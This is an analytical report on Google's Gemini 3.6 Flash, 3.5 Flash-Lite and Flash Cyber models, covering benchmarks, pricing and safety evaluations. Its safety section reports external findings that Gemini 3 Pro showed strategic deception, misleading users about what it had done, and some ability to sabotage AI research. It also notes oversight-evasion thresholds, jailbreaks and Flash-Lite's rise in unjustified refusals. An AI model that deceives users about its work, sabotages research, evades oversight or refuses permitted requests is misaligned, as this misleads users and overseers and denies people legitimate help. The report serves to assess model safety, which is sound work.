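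These win rates are approximate. Ratings on the current leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* mostly have margins of error of about 20 to 25 points either way. If the July ratings were similarly uncertain, the win rate against 3.5 Flash could be from about 55% to 65%, but 3.6 Flash would still be ahead.

The formula also gives 3.6 Flash a 92% win rate against human professionals. That figure is much more doubtful, because it depends on AI judges having the same standards as the people who commission this kind of work. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* notes that OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. It also warns that judges may reward polished formatting over substance. Each task is a single piece of work with full instructions, so the test leaves out the clarifying and redrafting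 that take up much of a real office job.

3.6 Flash did worse on AA-Briefcase, a harder test of office work. This private benchmark from Artificial Analysis consists of linked tasks from business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of source files. Google DeepMind lists "multi-week enterprise processes" among the uses that suit 3.6 Flash, so the test is relevant. In August, Artificial Analysis rated the next Flash model at 1132, a gain of 169 over 3.6 Flash, which implies a rating of 963 for 3.6 Flash.

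That is slightly below GPT-5.5 at its medium setting, which Artificial Analysis fixes at 1,000. It is well below MiniMax-M3, a model whose weights anyone can download, which scored just under 1,132. MiniMax-M3 scored only 44 on the broader Intelligence Index in June, so 3.6 Flash's advantage on that index didn't carry over to these long projects.

Google said that Hebbia, which makes AI tools for finance, and Harvey, which makes them for lawyers, both found 3.6 Flash particularly good at extracting information from documents, analysing charts and data, and drafting reports. This fits the model's strong chart and document scores, but it is weak evidence because Google chose which customers to mention.

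### Why the overall score stayed at 50

On launch day, Artificial Analysis gave both 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash a score of 50 on its Intelligence Index, one point below Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The two Flash models had similar results across the index, except that 3.6 Flash scored 72 points higher on GDPval-AA and 3 points lower on Humanity's Last Exam, at 38%.

Google's reported gains are consistent with a flat index score, mainly because the two cover different work. Only two of the eight benchmarks in the model card, GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench, count towards the index. 3.6 Flash improved most on three of the others: DeepSWE, MLE-Bench and GDM-MRCR.

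The gains that do count are worth very little after weighting. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a GDPval-AA rating and divides by 2,000 before adding it to the index, according to systems-analysis.ru. The contributions then work out roughly as follows:

- GDPval-AA: 72 ÷ 2,000 is 3.6 percentage points, and a 20% weight turns that into a gain of 0.7.
- Terminal-Bench: a gain of 1.8 points at a 16% weight adds 0.3, if Artificial Analysis saw the same improvement as Google reported.
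- Humanity's Last Exam: a loss of 3 points at a 12% weight subtracts 0.4.

The total gain is about 0.6 points, small enough that rounding could hide it or slight losses on other tests could cancel it out.

The 3-point drop on Humanity's Last Exam is probably more than noise, since it amounts to about 75 of the exam's 2,500 questions. 3.6 Flash may score lower because it writes fewer tokens, and longer reasoning often helps with hard academic questions. Google may also have focused the model's training on agent work, somewhat weakening its academic knowledge. The loss would matter more to someone asking difficult science questions than to someone automating spreadsheets.

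The index includes AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and Artificial Analysis reported no notable change on it. The 14-point jump on GDM-MRCR, the long-document test, may therefore reflect better retrieval without much improvement in reasoning about the retrieved text.

A similar calculation shows that 3.6 Flash has strengths that Google's table leaves out. Luna's leads on GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench alone would put it about 2.7 index points ahead of 3.6 Flash, but the actual difference is about one point. 3.6 Flash must therefore beat Luna on some of the remaining tests, which include factual recall, science questions and banking support.

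### Comparing scores from different months

Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 50 on the index in July, the same as 3.5 Flash. The older model had scored 55 in May, but its score fell when Artificial Analysis revised the index in June. Its GDPval-AA rating fell from 1656 to 1349 for the same reason. The revision replaced three tests with harder or revised versions and removed a fourth, IFBench, because it no longer distinguished between the best models.

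Gemini 3.6 Flash's score rose from 50 in July to about 52 in August, but this doesn't mean that the model improved. The August figure is inferred from Gemini 3.7 Flash's score of 56, which Artificial Analysis described as a 4-point improvement. On August 6, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a newer AI model for grading three of its tests and updated the banking test, which raised scores slightly. Most models moved by less than a point. Because of rounding, 3.6 Flash's 2-point rise could reflect a true increase of just over one point. Its GDPval-AA rating, which the update didn't affect, was still within a point of July's.

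Later versions are even less comparable. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase and a test of long PDF documents, dropped a set of graduate-level science questions and moved the GDPval-AA scale again. The safest way to compare 3.5 and 3.6 Flash is to use the two scores that Artificial Analysis published together on July 21.

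## Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: a faster small model at a higher price

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is the small model in the July launch, meant for tasks that developers want to run many times, quickly and cheaply. It is much better at agent tasks than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and finishes them in little more than half the time. But Google raised token prices, and Artificial Analysis found that the average cost per task doubled.

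### Bulk work and small jobs

In its launch demonstrations, Google had the model extract product features from a large e-commerce dataset and translate and summarise receipts. In jobs like these, each request is small and independent of the others. For example, the model might read an invoice and return the supplier, date and total in a fixed format. This takes little planning, so the developer mainly cares about price, speed and how often a field is wrong. Google Cloud also recommends the model for simple coding, and as a replacement for Gemini 2.5 Flash and, on easier jobs, for Gemini 3 Flash.

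The other main use is as a subagent, a model that does one limited job for another agent. The demonstration with 25 web designs is an example. The work would go roughly like this:

1. The user asks 3.6 Flash for a range of designs, and 3.6 Flash writes a short brief for each one.
2. The agent software sends each brief to Flash-Lite as a separate request. No design depends on another, so all 25 requests can run at once.
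3. Flash-Lite returns 25 finished pages.
4. The user picks a page, or 3.6 Flash reads them all and picks one.

Suppose that each brief takes 3.6 Flash 200 tokens to write, and that each Flash-Lite request has 1,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. Flash-Lite's share then costs $0.51 and the briefs cost $0.04, for a total of $0.55. Having 3.6 Flash write the pages would cost $1.54. If 3.6 Flash also reads all 25 pages to choose the best, that adds $0.30, so it helps if subagents return short results. (The token counts are invented.)

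Most of the time saved comes from running the requests in parallel, which 25 copies of 3.6 Flash could do too. Splitting up the work also slows the growth in input that makes long agent tasks expensive, because each subagent starts with a short brief instead of the whole history and returns only its result to the main agent.

The harder question is which jobs to hand down. One approach is to try Flash-Lite first and give any failed job to 3.6 Flash. If Flash-Lite costs S per job and succeeds with probability p, and 3.6 Flash costs L, the average cost is S + (1 − p) × L. That is less than L whenever p is greater than S ÷ L. (This assumes that both models use the same number of tokens and that checking the result is free, as it nearly is when software can run a test.)

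At launch prices, Flash-Lite cost a fifth as much as 3.6 Flash for input and a third as much for output. Trying it before 3.6 Flash saved money if it succeeded more than 20% to 33% of the time, depending on the mix of input and output. Google's temporary price cut for 3.6 Flash in August raised that range to 40% to 67%. Flash-Lite completes 54% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark, so on work of that difficulty it was clearly worth trying first in July, but whether it is now depends on the mix.

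### What each thinking level is for

Google recommends the minimal and low thinking levels for high-volume tasks where speed and cost matter most. It recommends minimal, Flash-Lite's default, for simple tasks such as routing (deciding where a request should go next). Medium and high are for subagents that write code, run terminal commands or call outside services.

Documents can go either way. Google advises developers to try both minimal and high, depending on how complex the documents are.

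The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't offer the minimal level, and neither does Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a model for speed and efficiency that Google released in November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. So developers who want as little reasoning as possible still have a reason to use Flash-Lite.

### Gains over 3.1 Flash-Lite and a mixed record against rivals

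Google DeepMind compares the model with its predecessor and with two small rivals, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Price or benchmark | 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 mini | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $0.30 | $0.25 | $0.75 | $1.00 |
| Output, per million tokens | $2.50 | $1.50 | $4.50 | $5.00 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.2% | 38.3% | 54.4% | 39.5% |
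| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 54.0% | 31.0% | 59.2% | 44.2% |
| MLE-Bench | 39.2% | 22.0% | — | — |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 1140 | 642 | 1171 | 907 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 74.0% | 54.3% | 72.1% | 50.7% |
| CharXiv, no tools | 74.5% | 73.2% | 80.3% | 61.7% |
| CharXiv, with tools | 76.5% | 75.6% | — | — |
| GDM-MRCR v2, 128K tokens | 72.2% | 60.1% | 42.7% | 35.3% |
| GDM-MRCR v2, 1M tokens | 21.3% | 12.3% | — | — |

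3.5 Flash-Lite improves on 3.1 Flash-Lite far more than 3.6 Flash improves on 3.5 Flash. Its 498-point gain on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, implies that judges would prefer its work to the older model's about 95% of the time. It scores 36 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, up from 25, with the biggest improvements on agent tasks. However, some of those improvements started from a very low base. Artificial Analysis gave the new model 16.5% on the banking test, up from 8.7%, so it still fails about five tasks in six.

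3.5 Flash-Lite compares well with some larger Google models. It matches Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro and beats it by 175 points on GDPval-AA, at less than a quarter of the token prices, but 3.1 Pro is 20 points ahead on Terminal-Bench. Flash-Lite also beats Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-Bench Pro (54.2% to 49.6%) and on the computer-use test OSWorld (74.0% to 65.1%).

Chart reading barely improved, with gains of about one point on both versions of CharXiv. That matters because processing documents is one of the model's main uses, and many documents contain charts.

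Flash-Lite beats Claude Haiku 4.5 on every benchmark where Google gives a score for both, and it costs 70% less for input and half as much for output. Results against GPT-5.4 mini are mixed. The two are effectively tied on SWE-Bench Pro, but GPT-5.4 mini leads by 5 points on Terminal-Bench, 6 on charts and 31 on GDPval-AA, where the gap implies a 46% win rate for Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite is slightly better at operating a computer and about 30 points better at finding passages in long documents. It costs 60% less for input and 44% less for output, so it's probably the better buy for most document work. For command-line agents, GPT-5.4 mini may be worth the extra money.

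The toughest competition on price came from open-weight models. At launch, Artificial Analysis scored DeepSeek V4 Flash at 40 on the index, 4 points above Flash-Lite. DeepSeek updated the model at the end of July, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) listed the new version at $0.14 for input and $0.27 for output, about half of Google's input price and about a ninth of its output price.

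### Why the cost per task doubled

Compared with 3.1 Flash-Lite, Google raised the input price by 20% and the output price by 67%. The average cost of a task in the index rose much more, from $0.04 to $0.09, even though average output fell from 20,000 tokens to 13,000. Splitting the bill shows where the increase came from:

| Average index task | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
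| Output tokens | 20,000 | 13,000 |
| Output cost | $0.030 | $0.033 |
| Input cost (the remainder) | $0.010 | $0.057 |
| Total | $0.04 | $0.09 |

The output bill hardly changed, because the drop in tokens almost offset the higher price. Nearly all of the increase must therefore have come from input. This is an inference from rounded figures, but even with the least favourable unrounded values, input accounts for almost nine-tenths of the increase.

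Artificial Analysis instead attributed the increase to the new token prices. At those prices, 13,000 output tokens and the old amount of input would have cost about $0.045 per task, half of the measured $0.09. The higher prices therefore explain part of the increase, but the new model must also have used more input or had less of it billed at the cached rate.

The central estimate is that 3.5 Flash-Lite used about five times as much input, but anything from about three to twelve times would fit the published figures, because 3.1 Flash-Lite's input bill is so small that rounding matters a lot. The most likely reason for the increase is that the new model takes more turns on agent tasks, as 3.5 Flash did in May. 3.1 Flash-Lite may have been cheap partly because it stopped early on tasks it couldn't do.

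Later measurements also suggest that input accounts for most of the model's cost on agent work. In late November, Artificial Analysis put Flash-Lite at $0.69 and 1.5 minutes per task on a revised index with different tests. At the measured speed of 327 tokens per second, the model could generate about 29,000 output tokens in that time, which would cost $0.07. Input would then make up about 90% of the cost per task. The model scored 12 on that version of the index, compared with a median of 21 for models in its price range.

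For agents, the higher output price matters less than the number of steps and how much of the input is cached. Even after doubling, Flash-Lite's cost per task at launch was less than a fifth of 3.6 Flash's $0.50.

### A million documents

Bulk work has no growing record, so its cost is easier to predict. Processing a million documents, each with 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, uses 2 billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens. With 3.5 Flash-Lite, the input costs $600 and the output $500.

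| Model | Standard price | Batch price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $800 | $400 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $1,100 | $550 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, at launch | $4,500 | $2,250 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, after the August cut | $2,250 | $1,125 |

The new Flash-Lite costs 38% more than the old one for this job. At launch, 3.6 Flash cost about four times as much as the new Flash-Lite. Google then cut the price of 3.6 Flash but not of Flash-Lite, so after August 3.6 Flash cost only about twice as much. A company that can wait for batch results could now use 3.6 Flash for about the standard price of Flash-Lite.

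The thinking level can affect the bill more than the choice of model. If Flash-Lite wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each document before its 200-token answer, the standard bill would rise from $1,100 to $3,600, which is more than 3.6 Flash would cost at its current price without that reasoning.

Whether the new Flash-Lite is worth an extra $300 per million documents depends on how many errors it avoids. If each error costs 10 cents to fix, the new model has to make 3,000 fewer errors to cover the difference, an improvement of 0.3 percentage points. That seems easy to achieve, but none of the benchmarks in the model card measures bulk extraction or classification, so a company would have to test both models on its own documents. It could also stay with the old model, which Google was still serving in November.

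The price comparison looks better for two groups of customers. Those who send audio now pay $0.30 per million input tokens, down from $0.50, because the new model has the same input price for audio and text. Developers moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash pay no more than before, since that model also cost $0.30 for input and $2.50 for output, according to *Gemini Developer API Pricing*, a copy of an older Google price list. In September, Google closed the 2.5 models to new users and recommended 3.5 Flash-Lite or 3.8 Flash for new projects, according to its API release notes.

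### What 350 tokens per second means

Before launch, Artificial Analysis measured Flash-Lite at 350 output tokens per second. That is roughly 210 to 280 English words, about what many adults read in a minute. At that speed, a 200-token answer takes 0.6 seconds and a 1,000-token answer takes about 3 seconds. The average index task, with 13,000 output tokens, would take 37 seconds, which matches the measured 0.6 minutes.

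Users also have to wait for the answer to begin. In November, Artificial Analysis measured this wait at 4.38 seconds, including any reasoning. For a 200-token reply, that would be about seven times as long as the time needed to generate the text. The wait should be shorter at the minimal level, where the model usually doesn't reason first.

3.5 Flash-Lite doesn't seem to generate tokens much faster than 3.1 Flash-Lite, which took 1.0 minutes to write 20,000 tokens, or about 330 per second. So the time per task fell from 1.0 minutes to 0.6 mostly because the new model writes a third fewer tokens. In November, Artificial Analysis measured the new model at 327 tokens per second, only 7% below the launch figure.

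Speed matters most when a person is waiting or when an agent has to finish one step before starting the next. It matters less for bulk jobs. Writing 200 million tokens one document at a time would take 6.6 days at 350 tokens per second, but running 100 requests at once would cut that to about an hour and a half. The main constraint is then how many requests Google lets a customer send. Customers with no deadline can pay less by using batch processing or Google Cloud's Deferred tier, which supports both Flash-Lite models and charges half price for requests that it aims to complete within 24 hours.

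### Whether it could operate a computer

At launch, Google gave conflicting information about whether Flash-Lite supports computer use. It wrote in the launch post that the model "now also has computer use as a built-in tool", but on July 22 the model's API page listed computer use as "Not supported". On launch day, Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's developer documentation, mentioned the feature only for 3.6 Flash, as a preview.

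Google changed the entry for Flash-Lite to "Supported (Preview)" on July 23, according to Tech Dev Notes. It is unclear from the log whether Google enabled the tool in the API two days late or the page had been out of date. The tool was listed as a preview feature, although Google listed the model itself as ready for production.

Google explains how the computer-use tool works in *Uso de la computadora*, the Spanish version of its guide. At each step, the developer's software sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as a click. A Google safety system can block an action or require the user to approve it first. Google also advises running the agent in an isolated environment to limit any damage. Each step adds another image to the input, so Flash-Lite's low input price is useful.

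### Settings that developers could no longer change

With the two July models, Google removed several controls that developers had used to shape output. A language model gives every possible next token a score, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. Three settings affect that choice:

- **Temperature** makes the choice more or less random. A low value favours the likeliest token.
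- **Top-K** limits the choice to the K likeliest tokens.
- **Top-P** limits it to the likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to P.

Google's servers now ignore custom values for temperature, top-K and top-P. Google Cloud lists Flash-Lite's defaults as 1.0, 64 and 0.95 respectively. Developers often set a low temperature for data extraction so that the same document gives the same result each time. Their software will still run on Flash-Lite without an error, but the results may vary more. Google suggests writing explicit rules into the model's instructions instead, which is a weaker control because the model still chooses words partly at random.

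Other changes do cause errors. Google Cloud rejects requests that set frequency or presence penalties, which discourage a model from repeating itself. Google also rejects requests that include the beginning of the model's answer, which some developers wrote themselves to skip introductory remarks or force a particular format. Google points these developers to its structured outputs feature, which makes the model follow a format they define.

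The changes to temperature, top-K, top-P and pre-written answers also apply to 3.6 Flash and later Gemini models. Google warned that future models would return an error for the three sampling settings instead of ignoring them.

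## Safety testing of the two public models

Google concluded that neither Gemini 3.6 Flash nor Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was likely to be capable enough to enable severe harm. It based this mainly on a comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it had tested in February. It published no scores from dangerous-capability tests of the new models. The conclusion is probably right, but the comparison is less convincing for 3.6 Flash than for Flash-Lite because 3.6 Flash is much better than 3.1 Pro at some coding and machine-learning work.

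### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company looks for models that could contribute to severe harm. The version in force in July, 3.1, covers four domains:

- CBRN, meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
- Cyber attacks.
- Harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour.
- Machine-learning research and misalignment. Here the concern is that models could speed up AI development beyond society's ability to manage it, or could undermine human control.

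Google has set one or more Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) in each domain. A CCL is the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to create a heightened risk of severe harm if Google added no safeguards. Google can release a model that reaches a CCL only after making a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL and tests models at regular intervals. If a model stays below the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the CCL. If a model crosses the threshold, Google examines how close the model is to the CCL and plans a response.

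Google has to run a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. For later versions of the same model, it repeats the assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the added capability could undermine the original reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Versions count as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Google presumably treats the July models as later versions of an existing model, since it describes both as part of the Gemini 3 series.

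### What Google found in Gemini 3.1 Pro

The results Google relied on in July come from Google DeepMind's February model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). In February, misalignment was a separate, exploratory domain.

| Domain | What a model at the CCL could do | Result for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Accurate, usable information, but not novel or complete enough at critical stages | Not reached |
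| Cyber | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | More capable than Gemini 3 Pro | Reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Odds of changing beliefs up to 3.6 times those of non-AI material | Not reached |
| Machine-learning research | Substantially accelerate AI progress, or fully automate a Google research team's work at similar cost | Average of 1.27 on RE-Bench, where 1 matches a human-written solution | Not reached |
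| Misalignment | Understand its situation and evade oversight well enough to threaten human control | Almost 100% on three situational-awareness tests, inconsistent on others | Not reached |

RE-Bench is a set of seven research-engineering tasks. Google uses the five that don't need internet access and gives the model 16 two-hour attempts at each. In one task, 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution cut it to 94. Google didn't say what average score would trigger the alert.

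Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), from another generation earlier, gives more detail. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on two sets of cyber challenges. The first covers single skills, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in this set, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it over the alert threshold. The second set simulates whole attacks, in which the model has to find a way into a network, map it and break in further. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of these 13 challenges, and this was Google's main evidence that it was still below the CCL.

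Google published no such counts for 3.1 Pro. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticized Google for giving only a quick summary of the framework tests it had run.

### The argument by comparison

Google makes the same argument in both July model cards:

1. Google tested 3.1 Pro for the framework's risks, and it reached no CCL.
2. 3.1 Pro was still Google's most generally capable model in July.
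3. Compared with 3.1 Pro, the new model has no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance in the framework's domains.
4. The new model is therefore unlikely to reach any CCL.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third step. The second adds little, because a model can be less capable overall and still be better at a particular dangerous task.

Google sensibly compared each release with 3.1 Pro, the last model to get a full assessment. If it had compared 3.6 Flash only with 3.5 Flash, small improvements across releases could have added up to a large one without triggering new tests.

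For cyber, Google ran tests on 3.6 Flash in addition to the comparison, because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold. Google DeepMind reported that the model "remains below the cyber CCL". Google had done the same for 3.5 Flash in May. It didn't describe the tests or publish a score for either model.

Google DeepMind mentions no extra cyber testing of Flash-Lite. Its stated reason for testing 3.6 Flash also applies to Flash-Lite, since both belong to the Gemini 3 series. But the omission is easier to defend because Flash-Lite is no better than 3.1 Pro at most technical work. It ties with 3.1 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro and trails it on Terminal-Bench and MLE-Bench.

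Flash-Lite could be more useful to an attacker than 3.1 Pro on tasks that both can do, because its token prices are less than a quarter of 3.1 Pro's. In its cyber assessment, Google tries to estimate how much a model would reduce the cost of an attack, and it accounted for the cost of running the model when it tested 3.1 Pro. The price difference probably matters little for sophisticated attacks, where the hard part is finding a model that can do the work at all.

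### Whether 3.6 Flash is really no more capable

The third step looks doubtful for 3.6 Flash. It solves 49% of the long programming tasks in DeepSWE, compared with 12% for 3.1 Pro, and scores 63.9% on the machine-learning competitions in MLE-Bench, compared with 42.6%.

DeepSWE and MLE-Bench are both relevant to the framework's domains. Google counts developing and using software tools among the key skills for a cyber attack, and a whole attack, like a DeepSWE task, requires many steps without help. MLE-Bench is even closer to its domain, since it involves training and improving machine-learning models. Google also uses general benchmarks when deciding whether a new version needs a full assessment.

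Google could reply that these are general engineering tests, and that a big gain on them needn't bring a model materially closer to a CCL. A model can win Kaggle medals and still be far from able to replace a research team. Google could add that it ran most of the February tests on 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power for reasoning, so the point of comparison was stronger than the ordinary 3.1 Pro in the benchmark tables. This second argument is weaker for cyber, where Deep Think made the model no more capable, but Google tested 3.6 Flash directly in that area.

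Later evidence supports Google's conclusion on machine-learning research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, and that humans were still involved even where AI was automating parts of the work. If that was true after a stronger model arrived, 3.6 Flash almost certainly hadn't reached either research CCL in July. But Google didn't have that evidence at the time, and its claim of no material increase in this domain still looks hard to reconcile with a 21-point gain on MLE-Bench.

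A few numbers would settle most of this:

- **Cyber:** how many of the 13 whole-attack challenges 3.6 Flash completes. The older set is less useful because Gemini 3 Pro had already solved nearly all its hard challenges.
- **Machine-learning research:** 3.6 Flash's average on RE-Bench, next to 3.1 Pro's 1.27 and the score that triggers the alert.

Google's framework allows lighter versions of its tests in this situation, and Google has used them before. In November 2025, it ran its full CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then a limited set on the final version as a precaution. A similar check on RE-Bench would have greatly strengthened the case for 3.6 Flash.

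The comparison is more convincing for CBRN, which depends heavily on scientific knowledge. 3.6 Flash seems to have gained little of that knowledge over 3.5 Flash, and it scored slightly lower on the academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

But the July model cards discuss only CCLs and leave out a newer, lower CBRN threshold. In April, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to catch "less extreme risks sooner", according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). One of them covers help with CBRN attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm. A model can be safely below the CCL and still reach this lower level. Google tested 3.1 Pro two months before the lower level existed, so the comparison with that model can't rule out that the new models reach it.

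The gap is smaller for the other new tracked level, which covers stealth and situational awareness. Its definition is almost identical to that of an older misalignment CCL, and 3.1 Pro had stayed below that CCL's alert threshold.

### Everyday content safety

Google also tests for more ordinary failures, such as answers that break its content policies. It publishes only the change from the previous model, in percentage points, and the direction that counts as an improvement varies from row to row:

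| Automated test | Better if | 3.6 Flash vs 3.5 Flash | 3.5 Flash-Lite vs 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, text | Lower | −1.35 | −8.14 |
| Policy violations, multiple languages | Lower | −5.45 | −0.92 |
| Policy violations, answers about images | Lower | 0 | 0 |
| Tone | Higher | −3.31 | +3.04 |
| Unjustified refusals | Lower | +0.25 | +5.32 |

3.6 Flash breaks policy less often than 3.5 Flash, especially across languages, and refuses reasonable requests about as often. It scored worse on the tone test, which measures how the model comes across on sensitive topics, including when it refuses. Google said the decline doesn't affect overall safety.

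Flash-Lite's results show more of a trade-off. Text violations fell by 8.14 percentage points, but unjustified refusals of borderline prompts rose by 5.32. Google called the increase in refusals a slight regression and said the model is more likely to refuse on sensitive topics. The two changes are probably connected, since a more cautious model will refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

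The extra refusals could matter in bulk work, where nobody reads every answer. Suppose 1% of a million documents are borderline, perhaps because they are medical records or complaints about abuse. If both models refused these at the same rates as Google's test prompts, the new Flash-Lite would wrongly refuse about 530 more than the old one. A company processing such material should check for refusals as well as extraction errors.

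The safety of either model is hard to judge without the underlying rates. A drop of 5.45 points could mean that violations fell from 6% to almost nothing or from 40% to about 35%. Readers also can't add up the changes across generations, because Google keeps revising the tests. Google reviewed flagged answers by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious.

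### Red teaming and jailbreaks

Google had specialist teams from outside the group that developed the models red-team them, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. For 3.6 Flash, it said the testers worked in its Trust & Safety organisation, so they weren't independent of Google. Both models met Google's launch requirements for child safety, and they did as well as their predecessors or better on its content policies overall. The testers also looked for problems that Google's strict policies don't cover, using 3.1 Pro for comparison, and found "no egregious concerns". Google didn't publish how many attempts the testers made or what share succeeded.

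Google also strengthened 3.6 Flash against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. It improved the safeguards against cyber misuse and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse, while training the model not to refuse beneficial requests. Google said it had recently strengthened Flash-Lite's safeguards too, but gave fewer details.

If the argument by comparison is wrong, these safeguards would be the main protection against misuse. Google gave no measure of how well they work, and it listed jailbreak resistance under known limitations for both models, saying it was still improving it. Google DeepMind used the same wording for the later Gemini 3.8 Flash. The October report on Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, has separate sections on resistance to cyber jailbreaks and to chemical and biological jailbreaks.

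### Outside evidence

No outside group appears to have published a safety evaluation of 3.6 Flash or 3.5 Flash-Lite by early December 2026. Google mentioned no external testing in either model's card, although independent groups had tested Gemini 3 Pro in several domains.

Google DeepMind summarised those groups' results in November 2025. The results are the closest outside evidence, since both July models descend from Gemini 3 Pro. In cyber, the testers found that the model was faster than people at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering, but did worse on hard ones. They also found it better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it didn't consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. These findings are a weak guide to what the newer models can do, because the testers used a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and Google released the July models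 eight months after publishing the results.

External testers also found that, in limited circumstances, Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception, such as misleading a user about what it had done. Google's experts accepted that this could occasionally affect real users, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at stealth and at understanding its own situation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at understanding its own situation.

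Neither July model card includes a test for cheating or deception in agent work, while the Argon report has a section on the subject. This gap probably matters more in practice than the missing CCL results for developers who leave 3.6 Flash to work unattended. They would need to check that the model's reports of its work are accurate, especially when a task has an easy shortcut.

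## How Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber finds and fixes software flaws

Google argues that Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, its small, cheap security model, can compete with a much larger one if CodeMender, the agent system around it, calls it many times and checks the results. Google's tests are fairly good evidence that the model finds more flaws than ordinary 3.5 Flash, but weaker evidence that it keeps up with the best rival models. Google compared it with those rivals on one benchmark, allowing Flash Cyber up to five tries per task and taking the rivals' scores from their makers.

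### Why one call isn't enough

A path through a program is the sequence of steps the program takes for a particular input. Each yes-or-no decision can split a path in two, so 20 independent decisions allow more than a million paths, and large programs contain far more than 20 decisions. A flaw may appear on only a few paths, for instance when a file is damaged in one unusual way.

One automated way to search for flaws is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, has found over 13,000 flaws since 2016. But fuzzing can be slow. The paper cites a median of 324 days for fuzzing tools to expose a flaw in the projects OSS-Fuzz covers.

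A language model can read the code and go straight to the parts that look suspicious, but many large programs don't fit in a single request. The median codebase in CyberGym, a security benchmark that Wang and colleagues built from OSS-Fuzz flaws, has about 387,000 lines. At ten tokens per line (a rough guess), that is 3.9 million tokens, nearly four times the context window of 3.5 Flash. Even when the code fits, a model working through it once will follow only a few of the possible paths.

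In *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Popa and Flynn (2026) call this the "search space problem". Their solution is to call a cheap model many times instead of an expensive one once.

### From code to patch

CodeMender is older than Flash Cyber. Google built it around its Gemini Deep Think models and used it to contribute 72 security fixes to open-source projects in the first six months, according to Popa and Flynn's *Introducing CodeMender* (2025). In July 2026, Google also opened a preview that let business customers use CodeMender with ordinary Gemini models, but not with Flash Cyber.

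The process is roughly the same with any model, according to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*:

1. CodeMender examines the files in a codebase separately, with several examinations running at once, and lists suspected flaws. For a routine check, it can scan only the files that developers have changed. Customers can also import suspected flaws from another scanner.
2. It builds the program and tries to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits any damage.
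3. It writes a patch (a change to the code) for a confirmed flaw and tests it.
4. A developer reviews the patch and decides whether to accept it.

With Flash Cyber, several agents search and check at the same time, then combine their findings into one report.

The second step matters because repeated calls produce more false alarms as well as more discoveries. If each call had a 10% chance of reporting a flaw that wasn't there, five independent calls would produce at least one false alarm about 41% of the time. Triggering the flaw is strong evidence that it's real, but failing to trigger it is weaker evidence that it isn't. CodeMender therefore leaves a finding open if it runs out of time during this step, according to Google Cloud.

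Writing the patch can be harder than the crash report suggests. In one of Google's 2025 examples, the report pointed to a buffer overflow, in which a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory, but the underlying mistake was in how the program kept track of nested elements in an XML file. CodeMender used a debugger and a code search tool to trace the crash to that mistake, and the final patch changed only a few lines.

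CodeMender also uses a language model to judge whether a patch would disrupt what the program already does. Developers still have to approve every patch before it enters the codebase (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, *Now in preview*, 2026).

### What Google trained the model on

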